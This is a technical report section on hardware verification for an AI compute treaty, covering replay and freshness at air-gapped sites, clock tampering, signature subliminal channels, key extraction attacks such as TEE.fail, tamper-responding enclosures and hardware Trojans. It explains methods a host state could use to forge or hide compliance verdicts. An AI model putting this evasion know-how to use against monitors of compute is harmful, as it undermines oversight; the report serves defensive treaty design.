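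Hardware support is the harder part. NVIDIA's H100 signs its reports with an elliptic-curve key. Version 2.0 of Caliptra includes circuits for ML-DSA, but only new chips built with that version benefit. Google began using a new root key for Android attestation in February 2026, but it is also an elliptic-curve key, with an ML-DSA key planned for later. According to Android Developers, older phones with factory keys cannot switch to the new root and will stay under the old one.

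An accelerator without ML-DSA circuits may still be able to switch to ML-DSA if it follows DICE, because updated firmware could generate a new key pair from the derived secret it receives at start-up. Inspectors would have to register the new public key while they could still trust the old signature, or challenge the chip in person. The read-only code would still check firmware with the old algorithm, so an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the chipmaker's signature and load altered firmware. The firmware's hash would still reveal the change if the first program measured it correctly.

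During the change, each chip that can sign with both algorithms should do so, and the verifying state should require both signatures. This is because mathematicians have had less time to look for weaknesses in ML-DSA than in elliptic-curve signatures. The parties should also put the hashes of all older verdicts in the dated log before elliptic-curve signatures become unsafe. Quantum computers are much less of a threat to a 384-bit hash, so the log would still show which verdicts existed before their signatures became easier to forge.

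## Proving a verdict is recent, including from air-gapped sites

A dated log can show that a verdict existed by a certain day, but the verifying state more often worries that a verdict is older than the host state claims. Suppose chip 48213 complied in the first week of March and signed an honest "pass". The host state could resend that report in June, while the chip was breaking the rule, and the signature would still be valid. Security engineers call this a replay.

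Replay is hardest to rule out at an air-gapped site, which has no outside network connection. Governments run some of their most sensitive computing at such sites, so a treaty that excluded these sites could miss the chips the verifying state most wants to check.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes three ways to establish when a machine produced its evidence. One uses a nonce, a random number that the verifying state sends for the chip to sign with its evidence. The verifying state notes when it sent the number, so the chip needs no clock. The method works only if the host state could not have known the number earlier, since it could then have had the chip sign in advance. *Epoch Markers*, a draft internet standard by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), requires at least 64 random bits for the nonces in its own protocol, which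 gives a single guess about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right.

A nonce dates only the signature. The measurement of a piece of start-up code, as Tschofenig (2026), in *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation*, notes, normally changes only when someone updates the code. Birkholz and colleagues show how to date the measurement too, provided that the chip can time a short interval honestly:

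greatest age of the measurement = time since the nonce was sent + time between measuring and signing.

If the verifying state sent the nonce two hours ago, and the chip reports that it took the measurement five hours before signing, the measurement is at most seven hours old.

A timestamp shows the actual date of a verdict without any message from the verifying state. The chip reads a clock and signs the time along with the verdict. This works only if the clock is accurate and nobody can change it. In many protected environments, the only available clock is outside the protection.

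An epoch identifier is like a nonce that all the chips share. A distributor sends out a new value at intervals, and each chip puts the latest one in its reports. The verifying state doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each of a million chips, but it has to trust the distributor and the delivery of the values. Someone who can alter the values can hold every chip in the same epoch forever. Signing and numbering the values would expose alterations and gaps, but Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot stop an attacker from delaying the values.

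An epoch must be long enough for reports from distant sites to arrive in time. But *Epoch Markers*, by Birkholz and colleagues, warns that if it is too long, a machine can produce evidence while it is in a good state and release it later. For very slow connections, the paper suggests preloading the machine with a list of future values. That would suit a remote sensor with an honest owner, but a host state that could read the list could have its chips sign a "pass" for every value in advance.

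### Signed after, signed before

If the clock is untrustworthy, none of the three methods can fully establish when the chip signed. A nonce or an epoch identifier sets the earliest time the chip could have signed. To set the latest time, something has to leave the chip and reach the other side.

The host state can hand over the report, or it can first send only the report's hash, which commits it to that one report, and hand over the report itself days later. If the verifying state sent the nonce at 9.00 and received the hash at 9.10, the chip signed the report within those ten minutes.

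One hash can cover the reports from every chip in a data centre. The host state arranges the reports in a tree of hashes, like the one in a public certificate log, and gives the verifying state the top hash. With a 384-bit hash function, the top hash is 48 bytes for any number of chips. The verifying state should sign a receipt, or it could later claim that the hash arrived late.

Under a standard called RFC 3161, commercial timestamping services take the hash of a document and return a signed statement containing the hash and the time. *Epoch Markers* reuses this format, but its requests always contain the hash of the phrase "EPOCH_BELL", so the response marks a moment without referring to any document. A chip that included this response in its signed report would show that it signed the report after that moment. Showing that it signed before a certain time requires a timestamp on the report's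 own hash.

### Gaps, restarts and restored memory

The signing time establishes only one moment in the week. Each verdict message also includes a counter and the hash of the previous verdict, which show whether the host state has withheld a verdict.

The chip should also count its restarts, as Trusted Platform Modules already do. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)* describes a command that reads a module's clock. The module reports how many milliseconds it has been running, how often it has reset and restarted, and whether its clock value is "safe", meaning that the module has not previously reported a later time. If the reset count was 7 last week and is 9 now, the chip has reset twice, and the verifying state should expect the verdict to cover every session between the two readings.

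It is harder to detect that old memory contents have been restored. A secure element may keep its records in a separate memory chip on the board, encrypted so that the host state cannot read or alter them. The host state can still copy the encrypted contents on Monday and put them back on Friday. The secure element would then read genuine records that are missing the last four days.

The remedy is a counter inside the secure element that can only go up. Each time the secure element saves its records, it includes the next counter value in them and then raises the counter. If the restored records contain the value 211 and the counter has reached 298, the records are old. The secure element saves first so that a power cut between the two steps leaves the records one value ahead of the counter, which is harmless. One-time fuses could hold such a counter, but only if it rises rarely. Using one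 fuse for each weekly verdict would require 520 fuses for ten years.

Software counters can disappear. Intel once offered them to programs protected by its SGX system. Cen and Zhang explain in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* that if the counter database was damaged, the service created a new one without any of the existing counters. The program using a counter had to detect the loss. A treaty should treat a missing counter as possible tampering, as it would a broken seal, because if the chip restarted from zero, the host state could erase its history by damaging the database.

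### Why a clock in the host state's hands is weak

Clocks would make all of this easier, and Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their 25 design goals for guarantee hardware. But a clock counts the cycles of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal on the circuit board, and the host state owns the board. The state can replace the crystal with a signal generator and run the clock at any speed, or cut the power.

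A Trusted Platform Module's clock is a tick counter that advances only while the module has power, so a week with two days of power off looks like five days. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)* describes a command that speeds the clock up or slows it down, in three sizes of step, to bring it closer to real time. Reference code from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) prevents anyone from setting the clock backwards, but lets whoever holds the owner's authorisation set it forwards. Under a treaty, this would probably be the host state, which could set the clock ahead and make a chip sign next week's "pass" today.

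A battery-backed clock keeps running when the power is off. The SGX service that Cen and Zhang describe had one in a small management processor separate from the main processor. It counted seconds from a reference point and did not give the calendar date. Each reading came with an identifier that changed if somebody replaced the battery or paired the service with a different management processor. The protected program could not prevent a reset, but a changed identifier showed that the interval between two readings was unreliable. A secure element on an AI chip should have the same feature.

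Intel later withdrew the service from Linux. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, support ended with version 2.9 of its Linux development kit, and protected programs on Linux servers had no way to get trusted time from SGX. The article said the counters were still available on Windows 10, but Intel's reply to Jangid__Mohit_Kumar on its forum said the service was not available on any platform. The reply also explained that Intel's server platforms do not include the management processor. Data centres therefore could not have relied on this clock even before Intel withdrew it.

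As a substitute, Intel suggested asking a Trusted Platform Module or a remote time server, through ordinary software outside the protected program. That software can delay the answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, notes that encrypting and authenticating the network packets does not solve this. The usual method of setting a clock over a network assumes that the request and the answer take equally long:

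correction = ((*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) + (*T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>)) / 2.

The chip sends its request at *T*<sub>1</sub> and gets the answer at *T*<sub>4</sub>, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at *T*<sub>2</sub> and answers at *T*<sub>3</sub>, both by the server's clock. The chip then corrects its clock by ((*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) + (*T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>)) / 2. Suppose a courier carries the messages and the chip's clock is already right. The request leaves on day 0 and takes six days, the server answers immediately, and the answer takes one day. The correction is ((6 − 0) + (6 − 7)) / 2 = 2.5 days, so the chip would set a correct clock 2.5 days fast.

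Researchers have tried to solve the problem by having machines check each other. In *Triad* (2023), a group of protected programs share a notion of time. Each program also compares its processor's time counter with the speed at which the processor runs instructions, and stops if the two differ by more than 5 per cent. An uncorrected error just below that limit would add up to about 8.4 hours in a week. A worse problem, described in *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), is that the machines in Triad adopted the fastest clock in the group, so one compromised machine could move the honest machines' clocks far into the future.

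In TriHaRd, machines compare clocks but never adjust their own to match another's, and they need regular contact with an outside time server. The design works as long as the attacker controls the operating systems of fewer than half the machines. A cloud customer may be able to assume this, but a host state controls all the machines at its site, and an air-gapped site has no outside server. Bettinger and colleagues also report that newer protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD guard the time counter against the software that manages them. That helps against a malicious cloud operator, but not against someone who replaces the crystal.

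The clock is still somewhat useful, because the verifying state can compare the chip's count of seconds with the time between two of its own nonces. Bettinger and colleagues cite research in which misconfigured Trusted Platform Modules ran up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. Over a week, that is an error of almost 55 hours, which the verifying state would easily notice. But the host state could slow the clock for three days and speed it up for the next three, and the total count would still match.

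### One courier a week

At an air-gapped data centre with 10,000 chips, a courier could deliver one nonce from the verifying state each Monday and collect the reports that contain the previous Monday's nonce. The chips can share a nonce because every report also identifies its chip.

A signature in this scheme could date from any point in the 168 hours between two visits. A crystal that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses

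604,800 seconds × 0.00002 ≈ 12 seconds

in a week. If the verifying state could trust the clocks, it would know the signing time about 50,000 times more precisely than the courier can establish it.

The host state could exploit this slack by setting the clocks forward on Monday morning, having idle chips sign a "pass" for the week that has just begun, and then loading other firmware until Sunday. The next report might expose the extra restarts, but by then the verifying state would have accepted a false verdict.

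The courier can instead bring the new nonce, wait while the chips sign, and leave with the reports. This adds almost no work. The chips sign in parallel, so the wait should be only an hour or two, mostly for the host state's own checks. Each nonce then ends one reporting period and begins the next, and the verdict program counts all operations between the two nonces, whatever its clock shows. If the host state delays a nonce on its way to the chips, any operations run during the delay are counted in the old period.

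The parties can tighten the timing further without connecting the site to a network. Each day, an official could read a nonce over the telephone, and a technician at the site could type it in and read back the top hash of all 10,000 reports. In hexadecimal, a 256-bit nonce is 64 characters long and the hash is 96. Even if the exchange took an hour, it would cut the window from 168 hours to one. The courier could still collect the full reports once a week.

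The full verdict messages take up only about 3.5 megabytes a week, and the site can send less because the verifying state already knows the chip identities, the approved measurements, the rule, the nonce, the next counter value and the hash of the last verdict. If the nonces define the reporting period and every result is "pass", the site only needs to send the signatures. A P-384 elliptic-curve signature, the kind used in the earlier estimates, is 96 bytes, so 10,000 of them come to 960 kilobytes.

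### Couriers, one-way links, beacons and inspectors

A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. It can deliver nonces to a site without letting data out, or send reports from the site without letting an intruder in. *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for machines that report without a challenge, and their reports can form an audit log of past states. The protocol depends on shared values from a distributor instead of nonces. The draft expired in January 2023 without becoming a standard.

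A random beacon publishes a new unpredictable number at fixed intervals. The American standards agency NIST runs one that publishes 512 bits every minute. The verifying state could broadcast its own by satellite or shortwave radio, and the site would need only a receiver. The host state could record the broadcast and play it to the chips late, but it could not play a number before the beacon produced it. A verdict that includes the number must therefore have been signed after the number was produced, but the number doesn't show how long after.

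| Method | How closely it dates the signature | Main weakness for the verifying state | Main worry for the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier who leaves at once | One week | The chips can sign at any time between visits | Malicious software on the courier's storage device |
| Courier who waits | An hour or two | It knows little about the days between visits | The same, and a foreign official on site |
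| Inward link or beacon | Earliest time to the minute; latest time at the next collection | The host state can delay the numbers | Hidden instructions in the numbers |
| Outward link | Latest time within seconds; earliest time from the last nonce | The chips may have signed soon after that nonce | A steady channel for secrets |
| Resident inspectors | Seconds or minutes | The host state can watch and mislead them | Spying |

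A courier who waits, together with a daily telephone call, seems the best choice for most sites, because both sides can understand every step. Resident inspectors can do more, because they can challenge a rack without warning and see which machine responds. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to each keep up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant in the other country. That arrangement lasted 13 years, but it covered only one plant on each side, and many countries have more than one sensitive data centre.

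The host state might fear that a nonce is a secret command, such as one that switches the chips off. It can rule this out by picking its own random number *r* and giving the chips the hash H(nonce || *r*) instead of the nonce, so the verifying state cannot choose what the chips receive. The host state reveals *r* with the reports so that the verifying state can recompute the hash. The host state still cannot prepare reports before it receives the nonce.

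### Secrets that could leave with the reports

Baker and colleagues treat protecting models, data and code from theft as a basic requirement for verification. At an air-gapped site, the reports may be the only data that regularly leaves, so the host state will examine them closely. It also has reason to be careful with storage devices. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant before its discovery in 2010, probably entered on a USB stick. Write-once discs that the host state supplies and scans would be safer than a courier's own device.

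The host state can check the predictable fields by computing them itself. Existing formats leave more room for hidden data. In SPDM, for example, the device adds 32 random bytes to a signed measurement report. A malicious chip could replace them with encrypted secrets, and 10,000 chips each sending one report a week could leak 320 kilobytes weekly. The treaty format should have no field that the chip can fill freely.

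The signature could still carry a hidden message, which Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the seismic stations, called a subliminal channel. The 1978 plan for counting missiles was meant to hide which silos held them, but ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,024.

To make an elliptic-curve signature, the chip chooses a secret random number *k* and calculates

*r* = the first coordinate of *k* · *G*, and *s* = (*h* + *r* · *x*) / *k*,

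where *h* is the hash of the message, *x* is the private key and *G* is the fixed public point on the curve. The arithmetic uses remainders. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature, and almost any *k* gives a valid one. Malicious firmware can therefore keep trying values of *k* until the last ten bits of *r* match ten bits that it wants to send. This takes about 1,024 attempts on average. If it encrypts those bits first, the signature looks like any other. Across 10,000 chips, it could leak 12.5 kilobytes a week.

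A recipient who has a copy of the private key can get much more, because they can rearrange the formula to recover *k*. The chip can then use *k* itself as the hidden message. Each signature carries up to 48 hidden bytes, so the data centre can leak up to 480 kilobytes a week. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 40,000 years. But a 32-byte encryption key fits in a single signature, and it might unlock a copy of the model that spies had already stolen.

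One remedy is to remove the choice of *k*. Under the RFC 6979 standard, the chip calculates *k* from the private key and the message, so the same message always gives the same signature. But the host state cannot check that the chip followed this rule without the private key. Deterministic signing also helps an owner who wants to extract the key. If the chip signs the same message twice and the owner disturbs one of the calculations at the right moment, the two results can reveal the key.

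BLS signatures are a better form of deterministic signing because each message has only one valid signature under a given public key, so the signer cannot hide data in the choice of signature. They also make threshold signing easy. Current NVIDIA chips do not sign their reports this way, and a quantum computer could break BLS too. ML-DSA, the likely replacement, allows many valid signatures for each message, so it also has a subliminal channel.

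With the signatures that chips already use, the host state can take part in choosing *k*:

1. The chip chooses a random number *k*<sub>1</sub> and gives the host state's checking device the point *R*<sub>1</sub> = *k*<sub>1</sub> · *G*.
2. The device replies with its own random number *k*<sub>2</sub>.
3. The chip signs with *k* = *k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>.
4. The device calculates *k* · *G* from the signature and the public key, and releases the report only if the result equals *R*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> · *G*.

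The chip has to choose *k*<sub>1</sub> before it receives *k*<sub>2</sub>, so it cannot control the result. The host state doesn't know *k*<sub>1</sub>, so it cannot calculate the private key. The chip must never use the same *k*<sub>1</sub> twice, because the host state could send a different *k*<sub>2</sub> each time and work out the key from the two signatures. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets use a similar method to stop a malicious wallet from leaking its owner's keys.

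A malicious chip could still refuse to sign for certain values of *k*, or signal by answering early or late. The host state should therefore record every refusal and release all the reports together at a fixed time. Existing secure elements would need new firmware for the joint procedure, and the verifying state would have to review it too.

### Getting revocation lists and firmware in

The verifying state checks certificates at home, where it has the latest revocation list, so ordinary weekly verdicts don't require sending the list to the site. The site needs the list only if something inside it does the checking, such as a resident inspector's computer, or chips that attest to each other before sharing data.

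A chip without a trusted clock cannot tell whether a revocation list is the newest one. In the SGX service that Cen and Zhang describe, the management processor handled this by generating its own random nonce and requiring the revocation answers to contain it. With a weekly courier, the answer would take a week. It would be simpler for the verifying state to sign the Monday nonce together with the hash of the current list. The chip would accept the nonce only if it also received that list, and would include the hash in its report. The host state could not then keep the chips on an old list without missing the week's verdict.

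The courier can also bring firmware updates. Both sides review and rebuild the update before the courier leaves, and the host state's technicians check its hash on arrival. After the restart, a chip that follows DICE has a new attestation key, and the courier can carry the key's certificate out with the next report. The verifying state gets confirmation the same day if the courier waits for the installation; otherwise it has to wait another week.

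An air-gapped site therefore needs a grace period long enough to include at least one courier visit. Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* warns that enforcing an update immediately could deny service to a large percentage of users. For an urgent flaw, the verifying state could send a courier early, or the host state could keep the chips off until the regular visit.

A host state that controlled the chip's clock could also delay the expiry of its firmware, weakening rules such as the three-month limit suggested in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A clock running 32.5 per cent slow would take about 133 real days to count 90. The chip could count 13 weekly nonces instead. The host state could then delay expiry only by withholding nonces, and the verifying state would notice the missing verdicts by the next Monday.

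## Keeping the signing key safe from the chip's owner

Nonces, counters and chains of hashes all depend on the assumption that only chip 48213 has its private key. The host state has the chip in its own building for years. If its engineers read out the key once, they can copy it to an ordinary server and sign messages there without touching the chip again.

### What one extracted key can do

As with a secret copied in the factory, the server can answer every nonce with a valid "pass" while the chip does whatever the host state wants. It can also fill in the approved firmware hashes, the next counter value and the hash of the previous verdict.

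Many commercial services accept a report from any genuine processor of a suitable model, so someone with the key from one second-hand machine can impersonate any number of machines. A treaty register lists each chip's public key, so the host state would need a separate key for every chip whose work it wants to hide. About 32 chips running secretly for a year would be enough to reach the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

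### WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two physical attacks on server processors. The first, reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025), took keys from Intel's SGX system on servers with older DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues then did the same on current servers with DDR5 memory, and also attacked TDX and SEV-SNP, the Intel and AMD systems that protect whole virtual machines.

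The processor generations in the table come mainly from Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and the times from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Processors | Intel Xeon, third generation | Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generations, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores |
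| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Keys obtained | Intel attestation keys | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, the signing key of a program inside a protected virtual machine |

Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same.

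The Intel machines in TEE.fail were fully updated. With a key from one of them, the researchers could sign any report on any computer. Intel's checking procedure gave its best status even to a forged report with nonsensical measurements.

They also ran two AI applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, without any hardware protection. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation because the researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. A customer who checked the evidence would have believed the data was inside a protected machine.

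The researchers also targeted Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all share one master key. They showed that a key from a single computer was enough to obtain the master key and expose the whole network. A treaty should therefore never have many chips share the same secret.

Ansari's argument that even a state could not plausibly attack thousands of chips one by one is no longer convincing for these server processors. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 servers if each holds eight. At 15 minutes per server, one team would need about 13 days of continuous work. If preparing each server made the job ten times longer, ten teams could finish in the same 13 days with about $10,000 of equipment.

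### From server processors to accelerators

The attestation keys came from Intel's processors, not from a GPU, and the GPU report the researchers presented was genuine. The deception worked because NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek. Someone with the processor's key can lie about which machine a GPU is connected to.

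A stolen Intel key is therefore not enough to forge a verdict that the accelerator's own secure element signs, though its holder could forge anything that depends on the server's processor, such as figures from the driver or the processor's half of a paired report. As long as the host state has the servers, the verifying state should not let a "pass" depend on either.

The results do not show that the accelerator's key is safe. TEE.fail used equipment for plug-in server memory, so the attack does not apply directly to a data-centre accelerator, whose main memory is inside the chip package. But the researchers did not need to attack the GPU's key, because they could use a genuine report from another machine instead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also notes that NVIDIA did not claim its protection could withstand sophisticated physical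 tampering.

### What the companies said, and what they can fix

Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD likewise said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no mitigations.

The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. The vendors' position works for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings. For a treaty, Schneier is right, because the party under suspicion has physical access to the chips.

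A repair would require new processors, because microcode cannot fix the memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a tradeoff between protection and memory size. Intel's earlier system for personal computers used a stronger method but could protect only up to 512 megabytes. Servers needed up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up some of the protection to reach that size. The researchers want further work on providing both, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

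A year later, in *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Much recent work instead tries to establish who physically controls a machine.

### Lists of machines, locations and owners

The simplest method is to keep a list of individual processors known to be in a secure place. A key from any other machine is then useless, because the vendor's certificate ties it to a processor not on the list.

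Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define it as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. It works in three steps:

1. The owner collects an identifier from each of its machines.
2. The owner signs a certificate that contains the identifier.
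3. The verifier checks that the same identifier appears in Intel's certificate for the machine that sent the report.

Sakurai reports that Intel now ships the feature with its attestation software, but only for Intel processors. His alternative, TEE Anchor, also covers AMD and Arm processors, and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check on the Intel machines he tested. An organisation can withdraw its endorsement of a machine at once, without waiting for the chipmaker.

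These methods protect well against a stranger with a stolen key. They do much less under a treaty, where the owner is the host state, because the state's endorsement would only confirm that the suspect has the machine. Sakurai leaves out attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's own machines, who matter most under a treaty. The treaty register already does what a private list would do, but an endorsement would add something if inspectors signed it after sealing the machine themselves.

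Location checks have a similar limit, because a nearby server with a copied key would pass a check based on signal delay. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain organisations, sends people to confirm that a processor is where its operator says it is. *Physical integrity* reports that this human check is the only one in operation, and that visiting every processor does not scale. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an academic proposal, instead ties the processor's report to a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud provider vouches for. Under a treaty, the provider would usually answer to the host state.

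*Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes, more usefully, that a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to the attesting machine. It proposes a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result. A treaty body could put a few computers that analyse evidence in a third country. But major powers are unlikely to put their largest AI data centres in a neutral state, so the accelerators need protection where they are.

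### Keys that never leave the chip

AMD's attestation key belongs to a separate security processor and, unlike Intel's, does not pass through the server's main memory. TEE.fail reports taking keys from a program on an AMD machine, but does not report taking AMD's attestation key. This suggests that a treaty chip should create, store and use its signing key inside the secure element.

This is necessary but not enough. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root attestation secret from Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone with that secret can forge reports for every firmware version, including future ones, so updating the firmware does not restore trust in the chip. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan. They disclosed their findings to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a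 security notice on the first part.

The Milan result is a problem for a treaty that relies on inspections. An attacker who works through software doesn't have to open the server, so its seals would be intact and an inspector might find nothing wrong. The secure element therefore needs reviewed firmware and well-tested circuits as well as a strong enclosure.

### Enclosures that erase the key

A tamper-responding enclosure goes further than a hard shell by erasing the key if someone tries to break in. A fine mesh of conductors surrounds the protected parts, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh. If someone cuts or drills through it, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the key. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors running when the main power is off.

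Alternatively, the chip can derive the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, using the same principle as a physically unclonable function. Damage to the wall changes these properties, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that the measurements may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. An active sensor can respond in about a millisecond.

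For a treaty based on verdicts, erasing the key is a sufficient response. The accelerator could still compute but could no longer sign, and the verifying state would notice the missing verdict within a week. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and investigating any accelerator that stops sending it. The verdict can serve as that signal.

False alarms would create work for inspectors. If 1 per cent of 10,000 enclosures erased their keys by mistake each year, inspectors would have to re-enrol about two chips a week. The host state could also pass off a failed attack as a false alarm, so inspectors should take away and examine each affected enclosure.

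### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3, the American government's security standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. At level 2, physical tampering must leave visible evidence. At level 3, the device must erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. At level 4, it must detect an attempt to get through the enclosure from any direction and cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages.

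In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so the devices are hard to assess independently.

The certificate is useful, but it provides less assurance than the treaty needs, because a laboratory tests a design against fixed requirements, while a state can spend years looking for an attack that those requirements do not cover. Chips with Infineon's weak key generator had passed formal certification. The United States and Canada jointly run the FIPS certification programme, so China would probably also want its own laboratories to test the enclosure.

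### The FlexHEG enclosure

The certified devices are small and produce little heat compared with an AI accelerator. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the project behind the guarantee processor, is the main attempt to design an enclosure for accelerators. Petrie and Aarne keep the processor and the enclosure separate so that different organisations can design and make them.

They have not settled on a size for the enclosure:

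| What the enclosure surrounds | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | An attacker probably needs advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam | Any layer between the chip and its cooler must be thin and conduct heat well |
| One accelerator board | Inspectors can replace it without touching the others | Cooling has to pass through the wall |
| A tray or rack | Engineers can design and install it sooner | Repairs are more frequent, and one breach exposes many accelerators |
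| A whole data centre | It needs no change to the hardware | Many people have to go in and out |

Cooling the enclosure is hard because an NVIDIA B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure, and an attacker could put a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio waves to detect changes in its shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

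Repairs may be a bigger problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Not every fault requires opening a server, but even one opening a day would keep inspectors permanently on site. Petrie and Aarne propose putting spare accelerators in each enclosure, so that it can stay closed after a few have failed.

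Like Ansari, they think evidence of tampering is enough for verification. They estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that a first version could be in use within one to three years. Protection built into the accelerators themselves would take much longer, because manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs and the older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for about another three to four years.

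These figures do not cover an enclosure that could stop a state attacking openly. Petrie and Aarne treat such an enclosure as a possible separate project, and think governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

### Seals and cameras

Tamper-evident seals and continuous video are the cheapest additions, and nuclear inspectors have used both for decades. Data centres usually have cameras already, but the host state could edit their footage, so the parties would need their own cameras with signed recordings.

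Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seal designs. They still expect it to be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing, especially if the parties use several types of seal together. But the host state may not need a large share. If it has opened 32 enclosures out of 10,000, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 62 per cent chance of picking at least one opened enclosure. A second random inspection would raise the chance to 86 per cent. Both figures assume that the inspectors can recognise an opened enclosure.

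### A state with years of access

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states probably can. They cannot say how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device after the first. That cost matters more than the cost of the first success, because the host state can practise on spare enclosures for years before it attacks a registered chip.

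Suppose that, after the practice, each key costs $100,000 to extract and one laboratory can manage one a week. These figures are invented.

| Limit on operations | Chips needed for one year | Cost of extracting the keys | Time for one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 | $3.2 million | 32 weeks |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 | $320 million | About 62 years |

At the higher limit, the enclosure is effective. A state could build more laboratories, but the operation would involve many people and leave thousands of opened enclosures for inspectors to find. At the lower limit, a government could easily afford the $3.2 million, and the verifying state would have to rely on finding one of a few dozen altered chips.

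An attack that destroys the chip is less useful to the host state, because the state loses an accelerator for every key it extracts. The state could replace the destroyed accelerator with an unregistered one and have a hidden server answer challenges with the copied key. Inspectors at the rack could expose this by disconnecting the replacement and challenging it through their own equipment.

The parties can also make a stolen key expire. If the secure element can accept new keys, inspectors could replace its key every six months, as long as they do so in person and don't use the old key to generate the new one. To hide a year of work on 32 chips, the host state would then have to extract 64 keys, opening each enclosure twice and risking leaving a mark or triggering the sensors each time. The parties should also count every enclosure that leaves the factory and keep the spares under joint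 control, so that the host state has fewer to practise on.

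## Checking that the chip matches its published design

A sealed enclosure protects chip 48213 from its owner, but not from malicious circuits built into the chip itself. Suppose the designer or the factory added a small circuit, known as a hardware backdoor or hardware Trojan, that changes "fail" to "pass" just before the secure element signs. The genuine key would sign the false verdict, the firmware hashes would match, and inspectors would find every seal intact.

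Attestation cannot reveal whether a chip differs from its published design, because the suspect circuits produce the evidence. Nothing on the chip can hash its physical circuits in the way that start-up code can hash the firmware before it runs.

Ordinary testing finds only circuits that misbehave often. A Trojan could stay dormant until one particular 64-bit number appears in its input, and testing every possible number at a billion a second would take about 585 years. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends electrical testing because it is cheap, but not as a substitute for examining the silicon.

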